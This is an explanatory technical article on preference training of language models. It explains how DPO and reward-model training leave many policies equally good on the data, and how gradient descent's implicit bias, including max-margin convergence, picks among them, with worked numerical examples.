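# Which of Many Equally Good Preference-Fitting Solutions Gradient Descent Selects

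## What does it mean for many policies to fit the same preferences equally well?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers show a judge, either a person or another model, two responses to the same prompt, record which one the judge prefers, and adjust the model being trained to produce more responses of the preferred kind. They usually adjust it with some form of gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the model's parameters, each in the direction that lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model matches the recorded choices. Even a large collection of choices covers a tiny part of the possible prompts and responses. Many different models can therefore match all the choices equally well, and gradient descent ends at one of them. These models may behave differently on prompts that no judge saw.

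### Policies, preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A language model gives a probability to every possible response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Researchers call this distribution a policy and write it $\pi(y \mid x)$. Preference training normally starts from a policy that has already learned to imitate well-written answers through supervised fine-tuning. Developers keep a frozen copy of that starting policy, called the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and measure later changes against it.

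A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected response $y_l$ (the loser). Pairs are popular because they are easy to collect. As Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a rater may not know whether an answer deserves a score of 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is better.

To turn these choices into a loss one needs an assumption about where they come from. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of preferring one response to another depends on the difference in reward:

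$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give even odds. With a gap of 1, the higher-reward response is preferred about 73% of the time, and with a gap of 3, about 95%.

Because only the gap matters, adding 100 to the reward of every response to one prompt doesn't change how well the rewards fit the preferences. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved that two rewards differing only by such a shift lead to the same optimal policy. The ambiguity that does affect the policy comes from gaps between responses that no judge has compared.

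The Bradley–Terry model can also misrepresent people's preferences. Suppose raters prefer A to B by 3 to 1, and B to C by 3 to 1. The model then implies odds of 9 to 1 for A over C. If raters prefer A to C by only 4 to 1, no set of scores can reproduce all three ratios, even though the raters' ordering is consistent. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a bigger network does not remove this kind of error, because the restriction comes from using scores at all.

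### Two routes from pairs to a policy

The older route is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first build an explicit reward model: they take a language model, add a linear layer that outputs a single score $r_\phi(x,y)$, and fit it to the pairs by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$. Then they let the policy generate responses, score them with the reward model, and update the policy to maximize

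$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

averaged over prompts. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average of $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over responses sampled from the trained policy $\pi_\theta$. It equals zero when the two policies agree and grows as the trained policy favours responses that were improbable under the reference. The penalty is there because the reward model is only trustworthy near the kind of response it learned from, and the number $\beta$ sets its price.

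This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}.$$

The solution multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they sum to one. The policy stays close to the reference when $\beta$ is large and concentrates on the highest-reward responses as $\beta$ approaches zero. Computing $Z(x)$ would require summing over every possible response, so this approach approximates the solution with reinforcement learning.

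Rafailov and colleagues found a way around the sum, and it gives the newer route, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Let $\rho^*(x,y)$ be a response's probability under the solution $\pi^*$ divided by its probability under the reference. Solving the formula for the reward then gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward last term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry model, and replacing $\rho^*$ with $\rho_\theta$, the same ratio for the policy in training, leaves a loss with no separate reward model in it:

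$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

$\theta$ is the list of trainable parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them. Each logarithm measures how far training has raised or lowered one response's probability relative to the reference. Multiplying it by $\beta$ gives the response's implicit reward. The winner's implicit reward minus the loser's is the pair's margin, and $-\log\sigma$ turns the margin into a penalty. The penalty is about 0.69 at a margin of zero, approaches zero as the margin grows, and increases as the margin becomes more negative. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of winners and lowers that of losers, with nearly full weight on badly ranked pairs and almost none on pairs with a large positive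 margin.

Developers now often train one model by several of these routes. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the three key parts of modern training recipes, and *Thomson* (2026) used two stages of DPO as a low-compute warm start before reinforcement learning.

In theory, the routes share an optimum only if the policy is flexible enough to express it. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives a counterexample with one prompt, three responses and a single-parameter policy. If one comparison dominates the data in this example, DPO reverses a preference and lowers the expected reward.

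### The same loss from different policies

For one preference pair, the loss at the reference policy is 0.693. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's. The ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's grows by a factor of four, the margin is $0.1 \times \log 4 \approx 0.139$, and the loss falls to 0.626. If training instead halves the winner's probability and cuts the loser's to an eighth of its starting value, the ratio also grows by a factor of four, so the loss is still 0.626.

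These are very different policies. In the second, both responses have become less likely, and the probability they lost has gone to responses outside the pair. Wills and colleagues point out that DPO compares ratios to the reference rather than raw probabilities, so the margins can be perfectly accurate without the generated text having improved.

Two policies fit the same preferences equally well when they have the same DPO loss. The loss depends on the policy only through one number per training pair, the margin, so policies with the same margins on those pairs have the same loss even if their off-data behaviour differs. Off-data behaviour is what a policy does on prompts or responses unlike those in the pairs.

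### DPO as logistic regression

The choice among equal fits is easiest to study in a simplified model. Describe each prompt and response by a fixed list of numbers, its features $\phi(x,y)$, and let the policy be log-linear: $\pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \exp(\theta^\top \phi(x,y))/Z_\theta(x)$, with a reference policy of the same form. Taking the log ratio to the reference gives $(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})^\top \phi(x,y)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels within a pair. As Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, write it out, the DPO loss becomes

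$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}})^\top \Delta\phi\big)\Big], \qquad \Delta\phi = \phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l).$$

This is logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Its input is the feature difference $\Delta\phi$, and the outcome to predict is always "yes, the winner won". Fitting an explicit reward model gives the same regression if developers freeze the underlying language model and train only the linear scoring layer.

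Real networks are not linear in their parameters, but they are roughly linear for small parameter changes. Using this approximation, called the linearized regime, Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, expand the DPO margin around the starting model and get logistic regression again. The features are now gradients, which measure how much a small change in each parameter would shift the winner's log-probability minus the loser's, multiplied by $\beta$. There is one feature per parameter, so even the small GPT-2 models they studied have more than 100 million. Sasaki and Sato caution that the approximation is not guaranteed to hold throughout the training of a large model, so results that depend on it are most reliable for short or gentle training.

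A model's parameterization is the way its trainable numbers determine its scores or probabilities. A log-linear policy, a scoring layer on a frozen network and a fully trainable network may all be able to rank the same pairs correctly. But gradient descent adjusts the trainable numbers, and the same step size can change the scores quite differently depending on the parameterization.

Preference pairs are separable if some setting of the parameters ranks them all correctly. In the linear model, this means that a single weight vector gives every feature difference a positive margin. If two judges disagree about the same two responses, the pairs are not separable. When there are more features than pairs, the pairs are nearly always separable, because unless the feature differences are linearly dependent, one can solve for a weight vector that produces any chosen set of margins.

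If the preference data are separable, some $\theta - \theta_{\text{ref}}$ ranks every pair correctly. Doubling it doubles every margin and lowers the loss, and this can be repeated indefinitely, so the loss has no minimum and approaches zero only as the parameters grow without bound. The direction in which they grow can still converge. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that it converges to the max-margin solution, the direction whose smallest margin is largest.

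### Fewer equations than unknowns

A squared loss avoids the runaway growth and shows the same selection in arithmetic one can do by hand. Suppose the features are accuracy and politeness, and there is one preference pair, whose winner is one point more accurate and two points more polite than its loser. Suppose also that the developer wants a margin of exactly 5. Let $x$ and $y$ now stand for the weights on accuracy and politeness (no longer for a prompt and a response). The weights fit the pair perfectly whenever

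$$x + 2y = 5.$$

One equation cannot fix two unknowns. The weights $(1, 2)$ fit, and so do $(5, 0)$, $(3, 1)$ and $(-1, 3)$.

When gradient descent minimizes the loss $\tfrac12 (x + 2y - 5)^2$ starting from $(0,0)$, every step is along the vector $(1,2)$, because the gradient is $(x + 2y - 5)$ times that vector. With a step size of 0.1, the weights move to $(0.5, 1)$, then $(0.75, 1.5)$, then $(0.875, 1.75)$, and converge to $(1,2)$. This is the solution closest to the origin, even though the loss has no term for length. Its length is $\sqrt5$, about 2.24, while another solution, $(5,0)$, has length 5.

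The same reasoning applies to any number of equations. In Zhao's proof, each gradient step is a combination of the data vectors, so weights that start at zero remain a combination of data vectors. Any other exact solution differs from the one gradient descent reaches by a vector that changes no prediction on the data. This vector is perpendicular to all the data vectors, so adding it makes the solution longer. In the example, $(5,0)$ is $(1,2)$ plus $(4,-2)$, and $(4,-2)$ contributes $4 - 4 = 0$ to the equation. Zhao also shows that gradient descent from zero, with no penalty, reaches the same solution as adding an explicit penalty on squared length and then shrinking that penalty to zero.

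This is implicit bias, the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well, even though the loss contains no penalty that favors them. The bias depends on the whole procedure, including the starting point. If the same descent starts at $(4,-2)$ instead of $(0,0)$, it ends at $(5,0)$.

Suppose both solutions now score a new pair, in which one response is a point more accurate and a point less polite than the other. The weights $(1,2)$ give it a margin of $1 - 2 = -1$ and rank the polite response higher. The weights $(5,0)$ give it a margin of 5 and rank the accurate one higher, even though both solutions fitted the training pair without error. The judge's single choice did not show whether accuracy or politeness had decided it, and gradient descent from zero set the weights in proportion to how much the two training responses differed on each.

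The smallest solution is not necessarily the best. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports minimum-length solutions for recognizing handwritten digits. On raw pixels, the solution had a length of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. With wavelet preprocessing, the length rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. Because the two solutions use different features, this shows only that a short solution in poor features can have a higher test error than a longer one in good features.

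### From the training pairs to unseen ones

Features also determine how training on one pair affects others. *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024) derives this effect for a network whose internal features stay fixed while its output layer learns. In the simplest case, where each response is one token (a word or word piece), each training pair changes the margin of an unseen pair in proportion to the product of two terms. The first is the similarity of the two prompts, measured by the dot product of their feature vectors. The second depends on the responses. It is 2 if both pairs have the same winner and the same loser, 0 if all four tokens differ, and $-2$ if the winner and loser are swapped. In the swapped case, training on one pair lowers the other's margin when the prompt similarity is positive. If either term is zero, the training pair doesn't change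 the unseen margin.

Large reward models that fit the same preferences about equally well can still score new responses differently. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times, for 25 reward models per task and model size. On held-out data like the training data, the 25 models had nearly the same accuracy. For the largest size, accuracy on a summarization task was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when the reward models were used to pick the best of 16 sampled responses, two models from different pretraining runs picked different responses more than half the time. Scores can also differ when the underlying network is shared and frozen. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten scoring heads trained separately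 on the same data, over one frozen model, gave clearly different rewards to identical responses, and constant offsets between the heads did not explain all of the difference.

These reward models are equally accurate, but none fits human preferences perfectly, whereas every solution of $x + 2y = 5$ satisfies the equation exactly. A developer who looks only at the fit to the preference pairs still has no grounds for choosing between the models, so the training procedure determines which one the developer gets. The remaining questions are which solution training reaches and how that solution behaves on inputs outside the training data.

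## How much do preference pairs leave undecided?

Take a prompt with only three possible responses, A, B and C. A judge prefers A to B, and nobody compares C with anything. The reference policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

Suppose one training run ends at the probabilities (0.80, 0.008, 0.192), the A-heavy policy, and another ends at (0.01, 0.0001, 0.9899), the C-heavy policy. Both make A 100 times as likely as B, so with $\beta = 0.1$ both have a margin of $0.1 \times \log 100 \approx 0.461$ and a DPO loss of about 0.489. The A-heavy policy would give the preferred response 80% of the time, while the C-heavy policy would give C about 99% of the time, and C could be an excellent answer or gibberish.

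Any policy of the form $(a,\; a/100,\; 1 - 1.01a)$ has this loss, for any $a$ between 0 and about 0.99. Lowering the loss doesn't necessarily reduce C's probability either. If B's probability falls to $10^{-12}$ while A's stays at 0.01, the ratio of A to B is $10^{10}$ and the loss is only 0.095, but C still has 99% of the probability.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) proved the general version in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Given any policy that minimizes the DPO loss, we can multiply the probabilities of all the responses in the data for each prompt by a common factor, and spread the remaining probability over the other responses in any way. The new policy also minimizes the loss. In the example, a factor of 1/80 turns the A-heavy policy into the C-heavy one.

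Two responses to a prompt belong to the same group if a chain of judged comparisons connects them, and a response without comparisons forms its own group. The margins fix the probability ratios within each group but not between groups. If a policy can set every probability separately, $g$ groups leave $g - 1$ independent ratios undetermined. The example has two groups, so one ratio is undetermined. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token responses, so a single compared pair leaves almost all of the independent ratios undetermined.

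Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this problem likelihood underdetermination. They note that if both responses become rare while the margin grows, the gradient shrinks and does little to make them likely again. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes the same problem as one constraint on two unknown probabilities. The solutions form a line that extends to the point where both probabilities are zero.

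### Optimal policies that avoid the training responses

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) determines how bad a policy can be while still being a global optimum of the DPO loss. It makes three assumptions: each response appears in only one pair, the policy has a separate parameter for each response, and the reference gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

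Under these assumptions the pairs are separable, so the loss approaches zero only as every winner-to-loser ratio goes to infinity. Fisch and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal in this limit exactly when the total probability of the rejected responses goes to zero and each preferred response keeps some positive probability, however small. In the three-response example, (0.99, 0, 0.01) and (0.01, 0, 0.99) are both optimal.

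Changing $\beta$ doesn't prevent this. In the reinforcement-learning objective, $\beta$ controls the penalty for moving away from the reference, but in the DPO loss it only multiplies the log ratios. With $\beta = 1$, a ratio of 10 between A and B lowers the loss to 0.095, while with $\beta = 0.1$ the same loss requires a ratio of $10^{10}$. A larger $\beta$ means the policy has to move less to reach a given loss, but the loss still approaches zero only as the ratio goes to infinity. Fisch and colleagues conclude that $\beta$ can slow the approach to a degenerate policy but can't stop it.

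The assumption about disjoint pairs is fairly realistic, because preference datasets usually have one or a few annotations per example. The assumption about separate parameters is not realistic, because a language model computes the probabilities of all responses from shared weights, so changing the probability of A also changes the probabilities of responses that resemble A. The theorem also establishes only that these optima exist. Which responses gain probability in an actual training run depends on the network and the optimizer.

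Still, experiments with real networks suggest that a low preference loss predicts behaviour poorly. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related losses, with seven values of $\beta$, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summaries to those in the dataset. For DPO, this win rate had little or no relation to the accuracy of the implicit reward, and the loss predicted it no better. Runs with a weak pull toward the reference did best about a quarter of the way through one pass over the data and then got worse. The paper attributes the decline to an under-constrained objective. The runs did not all have equal losses, so the results don't directly demonstrate ties, but they are what one would expect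 if the loss left a lot undecided.

### Does a separate reward model remove the freedom?

The reinforcement-learning route appears to avoid the problem, because its KL penalty applies to the responses that the policy itself generates. For a fixed reward it does leave only one optimal policy. To see why, take the solution $\pi^*$ from the previous section and substitute it into the objective. For each prompt this gives

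$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;=\; \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence in the second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so every other policy does worse.

But developers don't have a fixed reward. They have a reward model fitted to the same pairs, and these pairs constrain only the gap between A and B. Suppose the reward model gives B a score of 0 and A a score of 0.461, again with $\beta = 0.1$. The optimal policy then depends on the score for C:

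| Score for C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.943 | 0.009 | 0.047 |
| 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.008 | 0.192 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.9899 |

All three reward models fit the data equally well. The last two rows are the A-heavy and C-heavy policies, which differ only because of a 0.6 change in a score that no comparison constrains.

A reward model also leaves open a harmless constant that one can add to all the scores for a prompt. DPO fixes even this constant, because its implicit reward is the one member of each family of equivalent rewards for which the policy's probabilities sum to one, as Rafailov and colleagues showed in the original DPO paper. Adding a constant to the scores of A and B alone, however, changes the policy while leaving their gap unchanged. The data can't rule this out, because a judge who prefers A to B may think that both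 are good or that both are terrible.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that the policies the PPO route can produce are a proper subset of those that minimize the DPO loss. PPO, or Proximal Policy Optimization, is a common algorithm for the reinforcement-learning step.

Every policy from the PPO route also minimizes the DPO loss. Each policy has an implicit reward, and the policy's DPO loss is the reward-model loss of that implicit reward, so the lowest DPO loss can't be below the lowest reward-model loss. If a reward model has the lowest possible loss, the implicit reward of its optimal policy equals the original reward up to a constant for each prompt, so the policy's DPO loss equals the reward-model loss. The two minima are therefore the same, and every policy from the PPO route reaches the lowest DPO loss.

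Xu and colleagues show that the subset is proper using three responses with reference probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. If the trained policy gives the first two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$, which is zero whenever $b = 0$ and $a > 0$. So the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) minimizes the DPO loss. The PPO route can't produce this policy, because its solution multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, which leaves the third response at zero. It gives (1, 0, 0) instead.

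This counterexample works only because the third response has zero reference probability. Language models ordinarily give every response some positive probability. If the third response has a positive reference probability, a policy that favours it is optimal for its own implicit reward, and that reward fits the pairs as well as any other. The KL penalty in the derivation of DPO therefore doesn't exclude such policies. With a flexible enough reward model, DPO and PPO then have the same set of solutions. A practical advantage for PPO, such as the one Xu and colleagues measured, would then have to come from how the reward model scores new responses and how training searches for a policy.

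*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) makes a related criticism. The counterexample requires arbitrarily large errors in the learned reward and judges who never disagree. The paper drops both requirements and still finds that DPO and reinforcement learning need different coverage. DPO is guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy only with global coverage, which is a bound on how much more probability any policy can give a response than the reference does. Reinforcement learning needs this bound only for policies within some KL divergence of the reference. It can stay among those policies because it measures the divergence on its own samples. DPO has no such control, and its KL divergence from the reference can be infinite.

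Global coverage is a nearly empty condition for language models, because its bound can be finite yet too large to give a useful guarantee. If the reference gives some response a probability of $10^{-50}$, a policy that always produces this response exceeds the reference by a factor of $10^{50}$. The local bound is better, although Song and colleagues note that it can also grow exponentially with the permitted divergence.

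The subset proof assumes that every reward has a matching policy. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) considers the simplest such case, in which each response has its own unconstrained reward. There the best-fitting reward and the DPO policy correspond one to one, and DPO gives the same policy as reinforcement learning on the fitted reward if both use the same $\beta$. The two policies can differ when the models are restricted. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs cases in which the reward model is more flexible than the policy. In one, DPO learns a constant reward and stays at the reference policy, while reinforcement learning finds a better one. In another, DPO ends with the better policy, so a more flexible reward model doesn't guarantee a better outcome.

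### When the pairs determine a single policy

Preference pairs determine a single solution if comparisons connect all the responses and the judges disagree often enough. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) proved that the DPO loss has a unique optimum for one prompt with a finite list of responses and unlimited comparisons. They assumed that the sampling process can select any response for comparison and that the reference model gives every response a positive probability.

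Their argument uses the curvature of the loss. Suppose we change the implicit reward of each response $i$ by a small multiple of $v_i$. The curvature in this direction is a sum, over pairs of responses, of a nonnegative weight times $(v_i - v_j)^2$. If every pair has a positive weight, the sum is zero only when all the $v_i$ are equal. But we can't add the same nonzero constant to every implicit reward, because the probabilities must sum to one. In the three-response example, by contrast, the pairs that include C have zero weight, so we can raise C's implicit reward relative to the others without changing the loss.

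A function can curve upward everywhere and still have no lowest point. For example, $e^{-t}$ keeps falling as $t$ grows. The same happens to the DPO loss if A wins every comparison. A finite optimum exists only if, for every way of dividing the responses into two groups, each group wins at least one comparison against the other. Otherwise the loss keeps falling as the gap between the groups widens.

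A small example shows both conditions. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the reference is still (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). A beats B in three of their four comparisons, and B and C each win two of their four. The best-fitting rewards put A above B by $\log 3$ and C level with B. Multiplying the reference by 3, 1 and 1 and rescaling gives (0.667, 0.222, 0.111), and no other policy fits as well. Without the comparisons between B and C, A is still three times as likely as B, but C can have any probability. The optimum is finite here because the judges disagree. If A won all four of its comparisons, there would be no finite optimum, and the loss would keep falling as A's probability approached one.

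A unique optimum can still depend on how developers collected the data. Chen and colleagues also proved that the optimum is the same for all sampling frequencies only if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If they don't, comparing some pairs more often changes the resulting policy, even with infinite data. Sampling frequencies also affect the result in the one-parameter counterexample from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, even though its preferences follow Bradley–Terry. When comparisons of the first two responses far outnumber the rest, DPO learns the desired ordering instead of the reversed one, and other proportions can leave the policy where it started. So covering every response does not guarantee the best policy.

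No dataset can cover every response a language model could give. Guo and colleagues show that changing the loss could partly make up for this. They split the DPO loss into two parts. The first uses the labels to raise the log-probability of responses that win more than half of their comparisons and lower that of responses that win less than half. The second ignores the labels and penalizes differences in implicit reward between responses, which keeps the policy near the reference. Ordinary DPO computes both parts only on the labelled pairs, but since the second part needs no labels, one can in principle compute it over all possible responses.

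If one does this and an optimum exists, all responses without comparisons end up with the same ratio of probability to reference probability. Responses that mostly win have a higher ratio, and those that mostly lose have a lower one. This rules out the C-heavy policy, in which C rises to about five times its reference probability while A falls to a fortieth of its own. The A-heavy policy has the right order, with ratios of 2 for A, 0.96 for C and 0.02 for B. The rule sets C's probability by default, since the judges still haven't compared C with anything. A sum over all responses is far too large to compute, so any practical version needs an approximation.

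### Unseen responses, unseen prompts and competing features

The three-response example involves an unseen response to a familiar prompt, so more comparisons for that prompt would fix the problem. If a judge compared C with A or B several times, with mixed results, C's probability would no longer be free.

The DPO loss contains no term for an unseen prompt, so it leaves the entire distribution over responses to that prompt undetermined. If each prompt had its own parameters, the gradient for the new prompt would be zero and the policy would stay at the reference there. Real networks share parameters between prompts, so training changes their behaviour on new prompts according to similarities such as those in Im and Li's analysis. Preference training would be nearly useless without this sharing, because most users' prompts don't appear in the data. Reinforcement learning with a reward model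 can also train on prompts without labels, as Xu and colleagues point out, and its KL penalty then applies to them too. The reward model still has to score the responses by extrapolating from other prompts.

Ambiguity between competing features is harder to resolve, because it can remain no matter how many pairs are added. In the previous section's example, the weights on accuracy and politeness had to satisfy $x + 2y = 5$. A thousand more pairs with the same feature difference would only repeat this equation. One pair in which the more accurate response is less polite could determine both weights. If its margin had to be 2, so that $x - y = 2$, the only solution would be $x = 3$ and $y = 1$.

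Length is the standard example in real data. Fisch and colleagues relabelled a set of summary comparisons with a single reward model, and the longer summary won in 61% of them. They then selected from the relabelled pairs to build training sets of 30,000 examples, with the longer summary's win rate ranging from 20% to 80% across the sets. Longer summaries therefore usually won in some sets and usually lost in others, even though the same reward model had labelled every pair.

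How much a model relies on length also depends on its size and training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues had their trained models summarize held-out prompts and measured how well length alone predicted the implicit reward. Length was a much better predictor for the model with 1 billion parameters than for the larger ones, and a better predictor when training kept the policy close to the reference. They suggest that a model with limited capacity, or little room to move away from its reference, extrapolates more from simple features. All these models learned from the same summarization dataset, so the preference pairs alone did not determine how much the models relied on length.

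## Which solution does gradient descent approach when every pair can be fitted?

When a linear model can rank every training pair correctly, infinitely many weight vectors do so, and only some of them rely on response length. Soudry and colleagues showed that the hardest pairs alone determine which solution gradient descent approaches in the limit. But training approaches this limit so slowly that an ordinary run can end at a solution that ranks new responses quite differently from the limiting one.

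### The max-margin theorem

Let $x_i$ be the feature difference of pair $i$, and let $w$ be the change in the weights since the start of training. To keep the formulas short, set $\beta$ to 1 for now, so that the pair's margin is $w^\top x_i$. For separable pairs and the logistic loss, Soudry and colleagues proved that after $t$ steps of gradient descent

$$w(t) = \hat w \log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat w = \arg\min_w \|w\|^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ w^\top x_i \ge 1 \text{ for every pair } i.$$

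Here $\|w\|$ is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The vector $\hat w$ has the smallest norm among all vectors that give every pair a margin of at least 1. Its direction is the max-margin solution, because minimizing the norm for a fixed margin gives the same direction as maximizing the margin for a fixed norm. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets, and in the exceptional cases it grows no faster than $\log\log t$. The first term grows as $\log t$, which is faster than the remainder, so the direction of $w(t)$ converges to that of $\hat w$.

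The direction converges very slowly. For almost all datasets, its error after $t$ steps shrinks like $1/\log t$, while the loss shrinks like $1/t$. Halving the error left after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps, and by then the loss has fallen by another factor of 1,000.

The theorem holds for any starting point and any sufficiently small step size. In the earlier squared-loss example, changing the starting point permanently changed the solution, but with the logistic loss it affects only the remainder. Zhao notes that the maximum margin singles out one solution in separable classification, as the minimum norm does in regression. The L2 norm is specific to gradient descent. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) explains that Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, can approach a max-margin solution for a different norm. Deep networks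 show a related tendency. *Position* (Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) cites experiments on image classifiers whose margins kept growing after the training error reached zero.

### Why the hardest pairs come to dominate

Each gradient step adds a weighted sum of the feature differences to $w$. The weight on pair $i$ is $\sigma(-m_i)$, where $m_i$ is the pair's current margin. This weight is one half at a margin of zero and close to $e^{-m_i}$ at large margins.

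The parameters grow without bound. If a vector $w_*$ ranks all the pairs correctly, every feature difference has a positive dot product with $w_*$. Every weight is positive, so the step also has a positive dot product with $w_*$ and is never zero at finite parameters. Yet with a small enough step size the gradient must shrink to zero, which can happen only if every margin goes to infinity.

Now suppose the direction of $w$ settles, so that $w$ is roughly $g\,u$ for a fixed vector $u$ and a growing number $g$. If $u$ gives one pair a margin of 1 and another a margin of 1.5, their margins under $w$ are about $g$ and $1.5g$. The first pair then has about $e^{0.5g}$ times the weight of the second, which is about 150 times when $g$ is 10 and 22,000 times when $g$ is 20. Eventually almost all further growth comes from the pairs with the smallest margin, which are called support vectors or, here,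 support pairs.

The limit must then be a combination of support pairs. Scaled so that its smallest margin is 1, it has the form $\hat w = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i$, where no $\alpha_i$ is negative and only pairs with a margin of exactly 1 have a positive one. Any such vector has the smallest possible norm. To see this, take another vector $v$ that gives every pair a margin of at least 1. Then

$$v^\top \hat w = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v^\top x_i \;\ge\; \sum_i \alpha_i = \sum_i \alpha_i\, \hat w^\top x_i = \|\hat w\|^2 .$$

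A dot product can't exceed the product of the two norms, so $\|v\|$ is at least $\|\hat w\|$.

The logarithm comes from the shrinking weights. When the smallest margin is $g$, each step increases $g$ by an amount proportional to $e^{-g}$, so each further unit of growth takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the previous one. This argument assumes that the direction converges, which the full proof establishes, and that the loss has an exponential tail. Soudry and colleagues cite later work showing that losses with heavier, polynomial tails do not lead to the max-margin solution.

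### Ten pairs about quality and length

Suppose the two features are quality and length, and there are ten preference pairs. In nine of them, the long-winner pairs, the winner is one point better and two points longer, so the feature difference is $(1, 2)$. In the tenth, the short-winner pair, the winner is one point better and half a point shorter, so the difference is $(1, -0.5)$.

All margins start at zero, so all ten pairs have the same weight and the first step points along the average feature difference, $(1, 1.75)$. This direction already ranks all ten pairs correctly, since even the short-winner pair has a margin of $1 - 0.875 = 0.125$. But it misranks a new pair whose better response is 0.8 points shorter, because the feature difference $(1, -0.8)$ gives a margin of $1 - 1.4 = -0.4$.

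The max-margin direction is $(1, 0)$, which ignores length. This vector gives every pair a margin of exactly 1, and it equals $0.2 \times (1,2) + 0.8 \times (1,-0.5)$, so it is the kind of combination that the proof requires. Ten steps or ten thousand make no difference to the training accuracy, which is 100% from the first step on, but they do change the weights. With a step size of 1 and the loss averaged over the ten pairs, gradient descent gives:

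| Steps | Quality weight | Length weight | Length weight ÷ quality weight | Margin of the new pair | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.75 | −0.20 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 1.05 | 1.30 | 1.24 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 5.5 | 1.4 | 0.26 | 4.4 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.5 | 1.4 | 0.12 | 11.3 | 0.000001 |

The length weight never returns to zero. It stops changing when the upward pull of the long-winner pairs equals the downward pull of the short-winner pair. Let $a$ be the quality weight and $b$ the length weight. The margins are $a + 2b$ and $a - 0.5b$, so at large margins the two pulls are equal when

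$$9 \times 2 \times e^{-(a+2b)} = 0.5 \times e^{-(a-0.5b)}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad e^{2.5b} = 36 .$$

This gives $b = \ln(36)/2.5 \approx 1.43$. The short-winner pair then has 36 times the weight of each long-winner pair and 80% of the total weight, up from 10% at the start. The quality weight keeps growing like $\log t$, so length matters less and less relative to quality.

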